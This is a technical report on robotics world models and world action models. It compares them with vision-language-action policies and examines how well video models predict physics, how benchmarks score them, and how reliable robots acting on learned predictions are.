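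Ye and colleagues also moved DreamZero from the AgiBot to another two-armed robot, YAM, using 30 minutes of recordings of 11 tasks. It could then follow instructions to pick up objects that weren't in those recordings, including pumpkins and teddy bears. This is very little data, but the tests involved only picking things up and placing them. The two robots also have similar two-fingered grippers, and a robot with a very different body would probably need more data.

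In a separate test, DreamZero was given video of nine new tasks without any record of the movements. Twelve minutes of video of people raised the AgiBot's progress on these tasks from 38.3% to 54.3%, and 20 minutes of video of the YAM robot raised it to 55.4%. The standard errors are 8 to 10 percentage points, so either gain could be partly due to chance.

### WAMs by late 2026

A WAM may be able to choose actions without generating a complete video. In ZERITH V2.5, which Han and colleagues released in November, the policy uses the internal activity of a video generator after a single pass. On a real robot, it succeeded in 97 of 100 pick-and-place trials but only 8 of 20 trials of putting a liner in a bin.

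Learning to predict video still helped. When the researchers used the first 3,000 of 30,000 training updates only to teach the system to predict video of the target tasks, its success rate on a simulated benchmark was 18 to 19 percentage points higher than when it learned prediction and movement together for all 30,000. The benefit disappeared if those 3,000 updates covered only the noise level that the finished system would use.

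NVIDIA's product line has moved from VLAs to WAMs. GR00T N1.7, which NVIDIA (2026) released in April, was a VLA trained on more than 20,000 hours of first-person video of people. GR00T 2, presented on 9 November, is a WAM that builds on Cosmos. 易 (2026) puts GR00T 2's training data at about 403,000 hours of first-person human video, 10,000 hours of people using hand-held grippers and 23,500 hours of teleoperation, in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*, an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu. In a controlled experiment, increasing the amount of human video raised progress on 72 real-robot tasks from 50% to 70%. This is stronger evidence that robots can learn from human video than DreamZero's 12 minutes provides.

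In *Practice Makes Precise*, a post on NVIDIA's blog, Docca (2026) writes that GR00T 2 completed 40 of 50 new tasks "at least once" without a demonstration. Its average success rate on those tasks was 40%, according to 易. One demonstration per task raised the average to 71%, and five raised it to 95%. GR00T 2 is therefore much better at learning a new task quickly than at doing one without a demonstration. NVIDIA planned to release the model's parameters in December.

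Runway released Praxis-1 on 30 September with its parameters open for commercial use. Like DreamZero, it starts from a video generator, and users train it further for each type of robot.

### Agents that write control code

A general AI agent can control a robot without producing any movements itself. It receives the instruction and a camera image, along with a list of functions that the robot's software provides, and writes a program. For the cup, it might write:

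```
cup = find("cup")
pick_up(cup, grip_force=5)       # newtons
if not holding(cup):
    pick_up(cup, grip_force=8)
place(cup, inside=find("sink"))
```

The agent runs the program and checks the result. If the cup ends up on the draining board, the agent can look at the image, see that `find("sink")` returned the wrong surface, and rewrite that line. No one has to collect new demonstrations or retrain a network, and the corrected program can run again without the agent.

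Ye and colleagues point out that the approach works only if functions such as `pick_up` already exist and work reliably, and that errors can accumulate as one module passes results to the next. If the robot has no function for untying a shoelace, the agent must build one from simpler movements. But a function can itself be a learned policy. Docca notes that agents can call GR00T 2 to run skills in sequence and recover from errors. 易 reports that a robot with a reasoning model directing GR00T 2 assembled three kinds of toy, succeeding 97 or 98 times out of 100 for each.

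General models can now also compete with specialized ones. 易 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 74.8% on RoboLab-120, a benchmark of robot tasks, and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on the two-armed tasks in RoboDojo, another benchmark. Docca ranks GR00T 2 in the top three on both RoboLab and RoboDojo, but only among VLAs and WAMs, so the ranking doesn't show whether general or specialized models are better.

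The clearest difference is speed. GPT-6 Astra took 18.56 seconds to produce each response, enough time for DreamZero to update its movements about 130 times. An agent that slow can plan how to clear a table, but it needs code it wrote in advance, or a faster policy it controls, to respond to a slipping cup.

### The cost of missing touch and sound

Few models take touch or force as input yet. Ye and colleagues mention them only as signals that future WAMs might predict, and 易 lists touch among the areas where specialist robotics companies still have an advantage over general models.

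A simple calculation shows what a camera can miss. To lift a cup of mass m between two fingers, each finger must press with a force of at least

N = mg / (2μ)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ is the friction between finger and cup. With μ at 0.5, an empty 200-gram mug needs about 2 newtons per finger, and the same mug with 300 grams of coffee in it needs about 5. If the full mug is also wet and μ falls to 0.2, it needs about 12. The three mugs may look almost identical from the side. A robot without a force sensor can squeeze hard every time, which suits a mug but would crush a paper cup, or it can squeeze gently and risk dropping the mug.

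Vision can make up for some of this. The robot may see the cup begin to slip, and where its fingers stop shows how wide the cup is. Parada describes the Gemini Robotics 2 VLA as working from vision and language, yet it can tie knots and seal bags, which people do largely by feel. DreamZero struggles with tasks that need sub-centimetre accuracy, such as inserting a key. A sense of contact would presumably help, but Ye and colleagues attribute the difficulty to too few demonstrations of precise work. Comparing the same policy with and without touch on the same tasks would help separate these explanations.

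The shortage of data is harder to fix for touch than for vision. GR00T 2 could learn from 403,000 hours of human video because a camera records much the same thing whether a person or a robot is working. But video doesn't record force, and touch sensors differ from one robot hand to another. Training on human video, the method that has helped WAMs most, therefore teaches them almost nothing about touch.

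Sound is easier to collect, since video often includes it. NVIDIA trained Cosmos 3 partly on ambient audio, according to Axios' *Nvidia expands AI push with Cosmos 3 world model* (2026), and Gemini Robotics ER 2 accepts live audio. But the listed inputs for DreamZero and Praxis-1, which produce the movements, don't include sound. If a robot combined a reasoning model that accepts audio with a policy that doesn't, only the slower reasoning model would receive the sound of a cup breaking, and the hand would keep squeezing until that model intervened.

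## How well do current models predict physics?

Suppose a video model shows a cup sliding off a table and falling. A viewer can judge whether the fall looks right. An experimenter can film a real cup pushed off a table and compare the two videos. They can also fill the cup, wet the table or push harder, and check whether the prediction changes as the real outcome does. A planner depends mainly on predictions that respond correctly to such changes, but the best-known benchmarks mostly score appearance or agreement with a recording.

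### Scoring by judgement

*WorldModelBench* (2025) uses a model trained on human ratings to score videos. Each video can earn up to three points for following its instruction, five for obeying physics and two for common sense. If the instruction is for a robot arm to lift a cup and the cup swells as it rises, the video loses a physics point because a solid object should not gain mass.

In the test's original 2025 results, the commercial generator KLING scored 9.10 out of 10. *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (October 2026) reports 8.83 for a modified version of NVIDIA's Cosmos 3, the best of the newer models it tested. Scores may be too close to the test's maximum to show progress, since both models earned about 4.8 of the five physics points.

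Judges of this kind may also miss errors. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which GPT-5.5 correctly answered 88.4% of questions about the objects in a video but only 64.6% of those about the physics.

*IntPhys 2* (June 2025) tests whether models can judge which events are physically possible, using realistic computer-generated scenes in possible and impossible versions. In a typical pair, a ball rolls behind a screen and is either still there when the screen drops or has vanished. A model passes if it rates the impossible version as less plausible, so guessing scores 50%. At the benchmark's release, most models scored close to that, while people were almost always right. Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard* now compares newer models with humans on IntPhys 2 and two related tests. One of the related tests, MVPBench, pairs nearly identical videos that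 have opposite answers to the same question, so recognizing the type of scene doesn't help.

### Comparing a prediction with a recording

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Physics-IQ benchmark, which is built from 66 real experiments, each filmed twice from three angles. The model receives a text description and either a single frame or up to three seconds of video, and generates the next five seconds. In one experiment, a rubber duck sits in the middle of a row of dominoes, and in the real video the dominoes beyond the duck stay standing.

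A program marks the pixels where something moves in the real and generated videos. Three measures compare where the motion happens, when it happens and how much there is at each place, and a fourth compares the colours of the pixels. The basic motion score is the overlap between the real and predicted motion divided by the total area they cover together. If each covers 600 pixels and they share 400, the score is 400/800, or 0.5. Two real takes of the same experiment also differ slightly and average 0.68 on this measure, so a model that scores 0.5 reaches about 74% of the achievable score.

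Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, audited the benchmark and found unclear or wrong descriptions for 69 of the 198 test videos. In 59, something moved that had nothing to do with the experiment. They corrected these problems and scored each video separately:

s = ¼ [ min(1, r₀/v₀) + Σ min(1, vₖ/rₖ) ]

- v₀ is the model's colour error, and r₀ is the difference in colour between two real takes.
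- vₖ is the model's score on each of the three motion measures, and rₖ is the score of a second real take.

Capping every term at 1 prevents an unusually good result on one measure from offsetting a bad one on another. The corrections also changed the ranking of the six audited models, and Wan 2.2 fell from first to third.

| Scoring and input | Best reported score out of 100 | Date |
|---|---|---|
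| Original, several frames | 29.5 | January 2025 (history) |
| Original, several frames | 62.0 | January 2026 |
| Verified, one image | 34.8 (best of six models) | June 2026 |
| Verified, one image | 45.8 | October 2026 |
| Verified, several frames | 52.1 | October 2026 |

The original and verified scores are not comparable, but both have risen. The 62.0 comes from *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (2026), which used a latent world model to steer a video generator and choose among its finished clips. The October results come from the modified Cosmos 3.

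Some changes in score have little to do with physics. Better prompts alone raised OpenAI's Sora 2 from 15.7 to 26.5 on the verified scoring, largely because they kept the camera still. Sora 2 also scored 40.6 in a single run in October 2025 but 16.0 in December with the same prompts. A hosted model's score therefore applies to the service as it was on the test date.

Physics-IQ also provides evidence that generated videos can look realistic without being physically accurate. In the 2025 tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro picked out the first Sora's videos from real ones only 55.6% of the time, barely better than guessing, yet Sora had the lowest physics score, 10.0. In a clip from another generator, a burning match touched water and a candle appeared, which the match then lit. Motamed and colleagues found no significant correlation between realism and physics scores. With only eight models, though, a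 correlation had to be above about 0.7 to be significant. Sora's cuts to new camera angles also lowered its score. Motamed (2026) reports that the rankings still broadly match people's judgements when the models differ a lot.

### Measuring a law directly

Gao and colleagues avoid the need for a recording by choosing scenes in which a physical law fixes a ratio that a program can measure. A ball thrown at 45 degrees with speed v rises to a height H = v²/(4g) and lands at a distance R = v²/g. The ratio H/R is therefore ¼ at any speed, and the program can measure both lengths in pixels.

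Eight models attempted 40 such tasks, four times each. Visual consistency counts for 15% of a video's score and physics for 85%, and a video with a consistency score below 80 out of 100 gets no physics points. ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 did best, with an average of 57.8 out of 100.

The models averaged only 26.6 on free fall, which is what the cup does once it leaves the table. Every video passed the consistency check, which is worth at least 12 points, so the models earned on average at most about 15 of the 85 points for physics. An object falling from rest should cover four times the distance in twice the time, and in these videos it mostly didn't. Slow motion can't explain this, because playing a video at a constant slower speed doesn't change that relationship.

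Scores differed widely between tasks. All eight models scored above 93 on a task about liquid levels in connected vessels, but none earned a physics point on one about melting ice with a stone inside.

The measurements seem sound on simple clips, since computer-drawn animations that obeyed the laws of physics scored 97.5. On real model outputs, the program ordered pairs of videos the same way as a human rater 51.6% of the time, while two people agreed with each other only 56.6% of the time.

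The open model Wan 2.2 has scores on all three kinds of test. A judge gave it 4.45 of the five physics points on WorldModelBench, or 89%. It scored 32.2 out of 100 on Physics-IQ Verified and 35.7 on Gao and colleagues' exam. The scales differ too much to compare directly, but someone who saw only the judge's score would probably expect a much more reliable model.

### Copying the nearest case

A low score doesn't show what a model learned instead of the physical law. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?* They controlled all the data by training video generators on simulated two-dimensional shapes that moved and collided according to classical mechanics. *AxE* (2026) classifies their tests as covering situations like those in training, new combinations of familiar elements, and situations outside the training range.

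The models predicted familiar situations almost perfectly, and larger models and more varied data improved predictions for new combinations of familiar elements. Outside the training range, the predictions failed, and scaling up did not fix them. A model that had learned the rule for a freely moving shape, x = x₀ + vt, could apply it at any speed. These models instead copied the nearest training case, so a ball at an unfamiliar speed tended to shift to a familiar one. Colour mattered most in determining which case was nearest, followed by size, speed and shape, so a blue ball could turn into a square if the blue shapes in training had been squares.

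Several later results fit this account. Motamed and colleagues saw Google's Lumiere turn a red pool table green as soon as it started generating, presumably because most pool tables in its training videos were green. *Physically Viable World Models* (Thorpe, Tretiakov and colleagues, 2026) reports that language, video and latent models all tended to follow visual similarity when hidden physical properties changed. The network that predicted orbits without finding Newton's law is another example.

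In the pendulum study from November 2026, however, five of the six video generators reproduced an effect that had barely appeared in their training videos, which is hard to explain as copying. Nobody has run a conclusive version of Kang and colleagues' test on a leading commercial generator, because outsiders don't know what such a model was trained on and so can't identify the nearest training case. A generator trained on hundreds of millions of clips needs to extrapolate less often, but it will probably still need to for rare accidents.

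Large video models can also do things that nobody trained them for. *Video Models Are Zero-Shot Learners and Reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's Veo 3 by giving it an image and a written instruction. The model could outline objects, detect edges, complete symmetrical patterns and trace routes through mazes. With ten attempts at each five-by-five maze, it solved 78% of them at least once, compared with 14% for its predecessor, Veo 2. But Veo 3's success rate for a single attempt could be as low as 14%, and a robot usually gets one attempt. Solving a maze is also easier in one respect than predicting how a cup slides, because everything needed to solve the maze is visible.

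### Finding hidden weight and friction

Thorpe and colleagues built simulations in which the scene looks much the same while its physics changes. In one, a robot pours either water or a liquid as thick as honey. In another, a robot pushes a wall either near the top, which can tip it over, or near the bottom, which makes it slide. Vision-language models could name the relevant effects but missed outcomes that depended on crossing a threshold. Video generators produced coherent clips in which objects made physically impossible contact, and latent models could produce plans that looked plausible but were physically infeasible.

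Thorpe and colleagues argue that more video of the same kind won't necessarily fix this, because the same images are compatible with many values of mass or friction. They accept that a model could learn those values from the right interactions.

Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *PhysiCalWorld*, supply such interactions. Before planning, a robot makes a few exploratory movements, such as pushing a block at random. An encoder g compresses the resulting clip C into a single code, d = g(C), and the world model f uses this code in every later prediction. Training reduces the error:

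L = E ‖ f(z_t, a_t, d) − z_{t+1} ‖²

Here z_t is the latent code of the current frame and a_t is the action. During training, the clip comes from a different episode with the same mass, friction or other hidden property. The encoder can therefore reduce the error by recording that property, although it never receives the value.

Luo and colleagues trained models on 135 combinations of physical properties and tested them on 15 new ones, with 75 planning tasks in each simulated environment. The table shows success rates for one of their two base models when it was given no clip, a clip, or the true physical values.

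| Task | Hidden property | No clip | Clip | True values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block | Centre of mass | 53.3% | 62.7% | 60.0% |
| Move a two-joint arm | Joint damping | 52.0% | 61.3% | 86.7% |
| Bounce a ball into a cup | Energy lost in the bounce | 44.0% | 80.0% | 86.7% |
| Slide a puck to a target | Mass, friction and drag | 26.7% | 56.0% | 66.7% |

The gains with the ball and the puck are large. The other two are seven extra successes each and could be chance. Feeding the whole clip to the model worked about as well for planning in three of the four tasks, so the compressed code mainly saves computation. On the arm, predictions with the code held up better than predictions from the true values when damping went outside the training range, a small exception to the pattern Kang and colleagues found.

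All of these tests ran in simulation. The method assumes that the hidden properties stay the same, so it would need a new clip if someone refilled the cup. The exploratory movements must also involve contact, so a robot would first have to nudge a cup of hot coffee to learn how easily it slides.

### Building physical structure into the model

Physics has received less attention than controllability. Of the 200 works that Wang and colleagues surveyed, 17% had physics as a main contribution and 62.5% had controllability.

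The modified Cosmos 3 relies on a built-in forecast instead of a physical law. A frozen JEPA uses the first frame to predict abstract codes for the coming moments, and the generator keeps these codes in eight dedicated slots while it removes noise from the video. Training pulls the slots' contents towards the codes of the real future. On Physics-IQ Verified, this raised the score of Cosmos 3 Nano from 30.2 to 36.0 with one input image and from 38.8 to 45.1 with several frames, and it increased the number of parameters by only 0.45%.

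Longer prompts written by Claude Opus 5, with matching generation settings, raised the unmodified model's single-image score to 37.3, slightly more than the slots did. The best results, 45.8 and 52.1, required the slots, the longer prompts and a choice among ten partly finished videos. The same paper reports higher scores, 51.2 and 55.1, for a different Cosmos model trained on the benchmark's centre-camera videos. That model was tested on side-camera videos, so its training data had included the same experiments filmed from another angle.

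*EVEWORLD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a simpler rule, that one cup should remain one cup. Its program pastes a duplicate of an object into a training video and trains the model to remove it. Training gives that part of the picture more weight because the object covers so few pixels. The target object multiplied or vanished in one of 63 test videos, down from seven. On another benchmark, the rate was still 13.4%, down from 27.4%.

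Cui and Ma (2026), in *Physically Native World Models*, propose building in the mathematics of energy. The latent state would consist of positions q and momenta p, and a network would learn an energy function H(q, p) instead of learning the next state directly. The motion then follows from Hamilton's equations:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p  and  dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

For a falling cup of mass m at height q, H = p²/(2m) + mgq. The equations give a velocity of p/m and a constant downward force of mg. This is free fall, which the video models got wrong. The equations also keep H constant, so errors in the learned function can't make the cup gain energy. But a cup sliding on a table loses energy to friction, and these equations alone would predict that it slides forever. Cui and Ma therefore add terms for friction, control and whatever else the energy function misses. These terms must also be learned from data,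 and they matter most for contact and friction, which are involved in much of what robots do.

### What a score can show about understanding

Motamed and colleagues describe a disagreement about whether a model can learn physics by watching video. Optimists note that language models learned grammar by predicting text, and expect that predicting video will eventually require learning the laws of motion. Sceptics reply that a model that only watches can't tell causes from coincidences.

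Benchmark scores can't settle this disagreement, but specific failures are informative. If objects in a model's predictions fall without accelerating properly, the model either hasn't learned the law of gravity or isn't applying it in that case, and a planner that relies on the model will get the timing wrong either way. A success is harder to interpret, because the model may have learned the law or its training data may have contained something very similar.

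Comparison with a recording also penalizes accurate models when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose a cup is balanced so that it falls half the time. A model that correctly shows it falling in half its videos will match the recording only half the time, so it will score lower than a model that always shows the recorded outcome. A robot near a person needs accurate odds, and the headline scores on these benchmarks don't measure whether a model gets them right.

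Changing one property at a time would be more revealing. Halving the friction under a sliding cup, for example, should double the distance it travels before it stops, whatever the cup looks like. If a model predicted this correctly at speeds and on surfaces well outside its training data, it probably wouldn't be copying.

A planner may not need a fully accurate model. Thorpe and colleagues argue that the right model is the simplest one that preserves whatever could change the answer to the question at hand. If a cup is sliding toward the edge of a table, the planner may only need to know whether it will stop in time, and a model can predict that correctly even if it draws the reflections badly.

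## Do world models make robots and vehicles more competent?

Predicting a falling cup's path more accurately doesn't necessarily make a robot better at catching it. The robot may already have a policy that works, or the prediction may arrive too late to use. To find out whether a world model helps, researchers have to compare robots with and without one on the same tasks, and few have done so.

The September 2026 survey by Jena and colleagues found that only 4 of 160 benchmarks turn predictions into executed actions. Only 11 directly compare a VLA with a policy that uses a world model. Another 11 make a partial comparison, and the remaining 138 accept any policy without comparing the two kinds.

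Even 11 may be too high. The survey's breakdown by skill includes seven of them, and six of those date from 2019 to 2022, before Google DeepMind's RT-2 made vision-language-action models (VLAs) prominent in 2023. One of the six, AGENT, tests a model's expectations about what a character in a video is trying to do and involves no robot actions.

### What a fair comparison holds constant

Jena and colleagues define the advantage of prediction as a difference in closed-loop success, measured separately for each skill k:

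advantage(k) = S(k, world model) − S(k, direct policy)

They want separate figures because prediction should help more when the task is long or part of the state is hidden. A robot may not need to predict anything to pick up a cup in plain view, but it may need to if the cup has just rolled behind a cereal box. An average over both tasks could hide this difference.

Subtracting one system's results from the other's is informative only if the systems are otherwise similar. Both should learn from the same robot recordings and have networks of similar size. Their earlier training can't be identical, since WAMs and VLAs start from different kinds of model, but researchers can at least report how much each had.

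Computation is harder to match, because a planner that simulates ten futures uses far more of it per decision than a policy that acts at once. A fair comparison would give the policy the same amount of computation, for example by having it propose ten actions and choose among them without predicting their outcomes.

The robot, cameras, lighting, starting positions and handling of delays should also match. In tests of the WAM described in *OpenWAM*, the robot waits about 170 milliseconds for new movements whenever it runs out of planned ones. This matters little when the objects are still, but a sliding cup would keep moving during the pause.

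Finally, a comparison of policies needs enough trials. Reliably telling a 50% success rate from a 60% one takes about 390 attempts with each policy, but many robot studies make only 10 or 20 per task.

### Planning with predicted video

*World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) added world models to existing policies in simulation. A base policy proposes several plans, the world model generates a video of each, and a second policy scores the videos and picks a plan. The agent then acts, observes the result and starts again.

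The table shows results with a vision-language model as the base policy. The right-hand column gives the best result among up to 17 world models, so the gains shown are somewhat larger than a typical world model would provide.

| Task | Base policy alone | With the best world model |
|---|---|---|
| Recognize a partly hidden object | 50.3% | 64.8% |
| Find the place where a photograph was taken | 35.4% | 46.5% |
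| Explore a building and answer a question (score) | 45.7 | 48.6 |
| Use a robot arm | 44.5% | 46.5% |

The gains were largest in recognition and navigation, where the world model only has to predict how a room will look from another position. The robot arm, which also has to touch and move things, had only four more successes in 200 attempts, which could easily be chance. None of the five video generators used without further training helped the arm. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of predicting contact, friction and the robot's own motion, which fits the poor results on physics tests.

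A weaker base policy gained much more from a world model. That policy succeeded in 24.0% of the arm tasks by itself, and the best world model raised its success rate to 44.7%, about what the vision-language model achieved alone. A world model's apparent value therefore depends partly on how good the robot was without it.

Controllability was a better guide to success in the recognition task than visual quality, which was a poor one. The researchers measured controllability by how closely the predicted images matched what the agent saw after the same movement. Training on recorded actions and their results helps, but a strong enough generator can sometimes do well without it. A generator with 1.5 billion parameters reached 61.0% on the task after this training, while one with 14 billion reached 58.3% without it. Runway's Gen-4, which had no such training and took its instructions as text,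 had the best result at 64.8%.

More computation helped too. When the smaller model made an average of 11 predictions per episode instead of 3, its success rate rose from 53.4% to 61.0%.

### A stronger result as a source of training data

*WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, February 2026) scored videos from 14 world models on 16 measures, including image quality, smooth motion and physical plausibility. It then tested six of the models as planners on two simulated tasks, adjusting a bottle and pressing a bell, with 100 attempts at each. The best planner on the bottle task succeeded 20% of the time, and a different model did best on the bell task, at 35%. The VLA π0.5 succeeded 77% of the time with the bottle and 66% with the bell.

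This comparison favours the VLA. Each world model received only the first image and the instruction, and a second network converted its predictions into a series of movements. If the bottle had slipped halfway through, the plan could not have changed. Shang and colleagues call the test closed-loop, but it lacks the repeated observation that makes a closed loop useful. The planners also didn't compare alternative actions, so the result is little evidence for or against JEPA-style search.

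The combined video score correlated strongly with human judgements of the videos (0.83) but only weakly with success at planning (0.36). The second correlation is based on just six planners, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.9, so the data are compatible with a strong relationship or none.

The same world models were often more useful as a source of training data. Shang and colleagues had each one generate 25 examples per task and trained π0.5 on them:

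| System | Bottle | Bell |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 without training on the task | 2% | 5% |
| π0.5 trained on real data | 77% | 66% |
| π0.5 trained on data from the world model WoW | 45% | 71% |
| WoW as the planner | 20% | 21% |

With the bell, the generated data did about as well as real data; the difference of five successes in 100 could be chance. With the bottle, it did much worse, and data from the other five world models yielded at most 15% success. Still, WoW helped more by training a policy than by choosing the actions itself. Sutton's Dyna also used its world model to train a policy in 1990. A benchmark that tests world models only as planners would miss this benefit.

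### VLAs and WAMs on real robots

By the second half of 2026, most comparisons were between VLAs and WAMs. DreamZero's lead over two VLAs in February was an early result in favour of WAMs. In September, *OpenWAM* reported another. Its model, OpenWAM-α, succeeded in 99 of 120 trials across six single-arm tasks, including stacking blocks and hanging up a cup. LingBot-VA, another WAM, succeeded in 93, and π0.5, a VLA, in 66. The gap between the two WAMs and the VLA is too large to be due to chance.

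OpenWAM-α also outperformed π0.5 on RoboDojo, a harder set of 18 real tasks for three two-armed robots. It succeeded in 44 of 180 trials (24.4%), compared with 23 for π0.5 (12.8%). It stacked bowls and stored an object in a safe in all ten trials of each task, but never completed seven others, including making bread and plugging in a charger.

These results show that a WAM can beat a leading VLA on real robots, but they don't show that predicting video is the reason. The two models had different earlier training, and OpenWAM-α's developers ran the single-arm comparison themselves. Several of them, including the first author, had also helped create RoboDojo.

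RoboDojo's simulated tasks gave the opposite ranking. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 policies on 42 tasks, usually with 150 trials per task. In the results frozen in July, the best VLA succeeded in 8.8% of trials and the best WAM in 3.8%, while expert human operators using virtual-reality controls succeeded in 76.0%. The policies did worst on tasks with open-ended instructions, where none exceeded 1.7% and the human operators reached 79.8%. OpenWAM-α later became the best WAM in these simulations but still trailed the best VLAs.

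The low scores quickly became outdated. The Chinese technology site Huxiu later reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo's two-armed tasks. That may not be the same measure as the July average of 8.8%, but it is a reason not to treat 8.8% as a limit on what AI can do.

### Does learning to predict help in unfamiliar conditions?

*OpenWAM* found that WAMs fitted familiar simulated tasks better than VLAs did, but coped less well with unfamiliar ones. This runs against the hope that a robot with a world model will cope better with change because it understands how things move. On LIBERO-Plus, a simulated test that changes the camera angle, lighting, layout and other conditions, the VLA π0.5 averaged 84.4% and the WAM OpenWAM-α averaged 69.2%. Most of the gap came from moving the camera and adding image noise. When the camera moved, π0.5 succeeded 78.4% of the time and OpenWAM-α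 33.8%, and image noise had a similar effect.

Its developers suggest that errors accumulate as a WAM predicts further ahead, and that predicting pixels makes it sensitive to changes in the image. Results from two other WAMs support this explanation. One predicts a single future frame, the other predicts abstract V-JEPA 2.1 codes, and both scored above 82%. A third WAM, which predicts several frames of video, reached 83.4% after training on much more single-arm data, so more data can make up for at least part of the weakness.

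Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Designing World Action Models*, found the reverse pattern with a more controlled method. They trained versions of one model that differed only in what they learned to predict. On LIBERO-Plus, a version that learned only to copy recorded actions, as a standard VLA does, succeeded 77.96% of the time. Learning to predict video as well raised this to 81.22%. The gain was about 13 percentage points when the camera moved, but zero when the robot's starting position or the layout changed. On familiar tasks, every version with an extra prediction objective did worse than the one that only copied actions.

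*OpenWAM* compares finished systems, so it is the better guide to which available model to use. The study by Tang and colleagues is stronger evidence about the effect of video prediction itself, because fewer other things changed. However, its familiar tasks used a humanoid with five-fingered hands and its unfamiliar tasks used a single arm, so the robot and the tasks changed along with the degree of familiarity.

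Tang and colleagues also altered the predictions while the policy was acting. Mixing random noise into the predicted frames changed the actions by less than 1%. Reversing the order of the frames cut the success rate by 24 to 32 percentage points in unfamiliar conditions and by 6 to 11 in familiar ones. The policy evidently relied on the order of events, such as the hand closing before the cup rises, and very little on the exact image. This may help explain why better-looking video often doesn't lead to better actions.

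Some of these findings were checked against real robot recordings from the DROID dataset, where learning to predict video raised the share of action values predicted to within 0.1 from 49.9% to 51.8%. But no robot carried out the predicted actions, and a model that predicts recorded actions well can still behave poorly when it controls a robot.

Success rates can also miss differences in how a robot behaves. Two robots that fail to pick up a cup both score zero, even if one of them also knocks over the glasses beside it. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) reports that in simulation WAMs often made more progress with the target object than VLAs did, and disturbed other objects less. This is an association between model type and behaviour, so prediction may not be the cause of the difference.

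### Waymo's injury record

Waymo's driverless cars give more than half a million rides a week on city streets, although Waymo suspended freeway rides in November 2026. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. In that analysis, Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been over the same distance.

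The human crash rate has to come from driving comparable to that of Waymo's cars, because crash rates differ between busy city streets and open roads. An outside analysis of the same data would make the estimate more reliable, but the cars have driven far enough, and the difference in crash rates is large enough, to provide serious evidence of competence within Waymo's service areas.

Waymo's comparison is between human drivers and a complete service, including its sensors, maps, driving software and human support, so it is not evidence about world models in particular. A world model could help train a driving policy by generating rare situations, such as a child running out from behind a lorry. To measure that contribution, Waymo would have to compare policies trained with and without a world model in the same cars on the same roads.

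### From success rates to reliable robots

Researchers rarely report robot results in a way that allows a similar judgement. A video shows that a robot succeeded at least once, but not how many attempts it took. A success rate from a fixed number of trials is better evidence, but factory operators and households also need to know how often someone will have to step in.

Suppose a robot attempts 30 jobs an hour and every failure needs a person. The average time between interventions, in hours, is then:

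T = 1 / (30 × (1 − s))

where s is the success rate. The table applies this to three measured rates and one target. The original tests ran at other speeds, so the times are only illustrative.

| Success rate | Example | Time between interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 24.4% | OpenWAM-α on RoboDojo's real tasks | Under 3 minutes |
| 82.5% | OpenWAM-α on six single-arm tasks | 11 minutes |
| 97.5% | GR00T 2 assembling toys with a reasoning model | 80 minutes |
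| 99.6% | A target for one intervention per shift | About 8 hours |

A robot that succeeds 97.5% of the time would still interrupt someone about six times in an eight-hour shift, even though it looks nearly finished in a demonstration. That could be acceptable in a warehouse where one person looks after several robots and a failure means a dropped parcel, but much less so in a home where the owner is out and the robot is carrying a kettle.

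Proving reliability also takes many more trials than proving that a robot can do a task. OpenWAM-α stacked bowls successfully in ten out of ten trials, but at 95% confidence its true failure rate could still be as high as 26%. A robot would need about 720 successes in a row to support a claim of no more than one failure in 240 jobs, which is one per shift at the speed above. Those trials would have to include the lighting, objects and clutter it will meet in use. RoboDojo fixes the lighting and camera positions and resets each scene to a set layout, which makes its comparisons fairer but leaves out much of the variation in a real kitchen.

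Remote operators also make a robot's reliability harder to measure. If a person takes control whenever the robot gets stuck, nearly every job may be completed even though the robot's policy often fails. The completion rate then describes the robot and the operator together. To measure the reliability of the robot alone, evaluators would have to count every remote takeover as an intervention and report how many hours the robot worked without one.

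## How predictable is a machine that acts on learned predictions?

A robot that succeeds 97.5% of the time fails at one job in 40. If every failure involves a wet cup, the owner can dry the cups first, but if the failures follow no visible pattern, someone has to watch every job. Learned predictions can make failures hard to foresee because small errors grow as the world model predicts further ahead, because a search tends to pick plans whose outcomes the model predicts wrongly, and because the training data never cover everything a robot will meet.

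### How small errors grow

Let e be the largest error a world model makes in one step when it starts from the true state. Let L be the largest factor by which one step can multiply the difference between two starting states. If two cups start 1 centimetre apart and end the step 1.1 centimetres apart, L is at least 1.1.

After one step, the error d₁ is at most e. The model then starts its second step from a state that is already wrong. Even perfect physics could stretch that error to L × e, and the model adds up to e of its own. The same thing happens at every later step:

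dₙ ≤ L × dₙ₋₁ + e

Applying this n times gives a geometric series:

dₙ ≤ e(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹) = e(Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1)

If L is 1, the series adds up to n × e. The table shows the largest possible error when e is 1 centimetre.

| L | After 5 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.1 cm | 9.9 cm |
| 1.0 | 5 cm | 50 cm |
| 1.1 | 6.1 cm | 11.6 m |

Marbles released at different points in a bowl all come to rest at the bottom, so over time L is effectively below 1 and old errors fade. With a cup balanced on the edge of a table, small errors grow instead, because a difference of a millimetre can change which way it tips.

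*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) proved a version of this bound for environments with random outcomes, and showed that L can be the smaller of the model's stretching factor and the environment's. The error can reach the bound when the model is deterministic and linear. In other cases it may be far smaller, because errors partly cancel or because something stops them growing. For example, a cup on a one-metre table can't be 11.6 metres from its predicted position.

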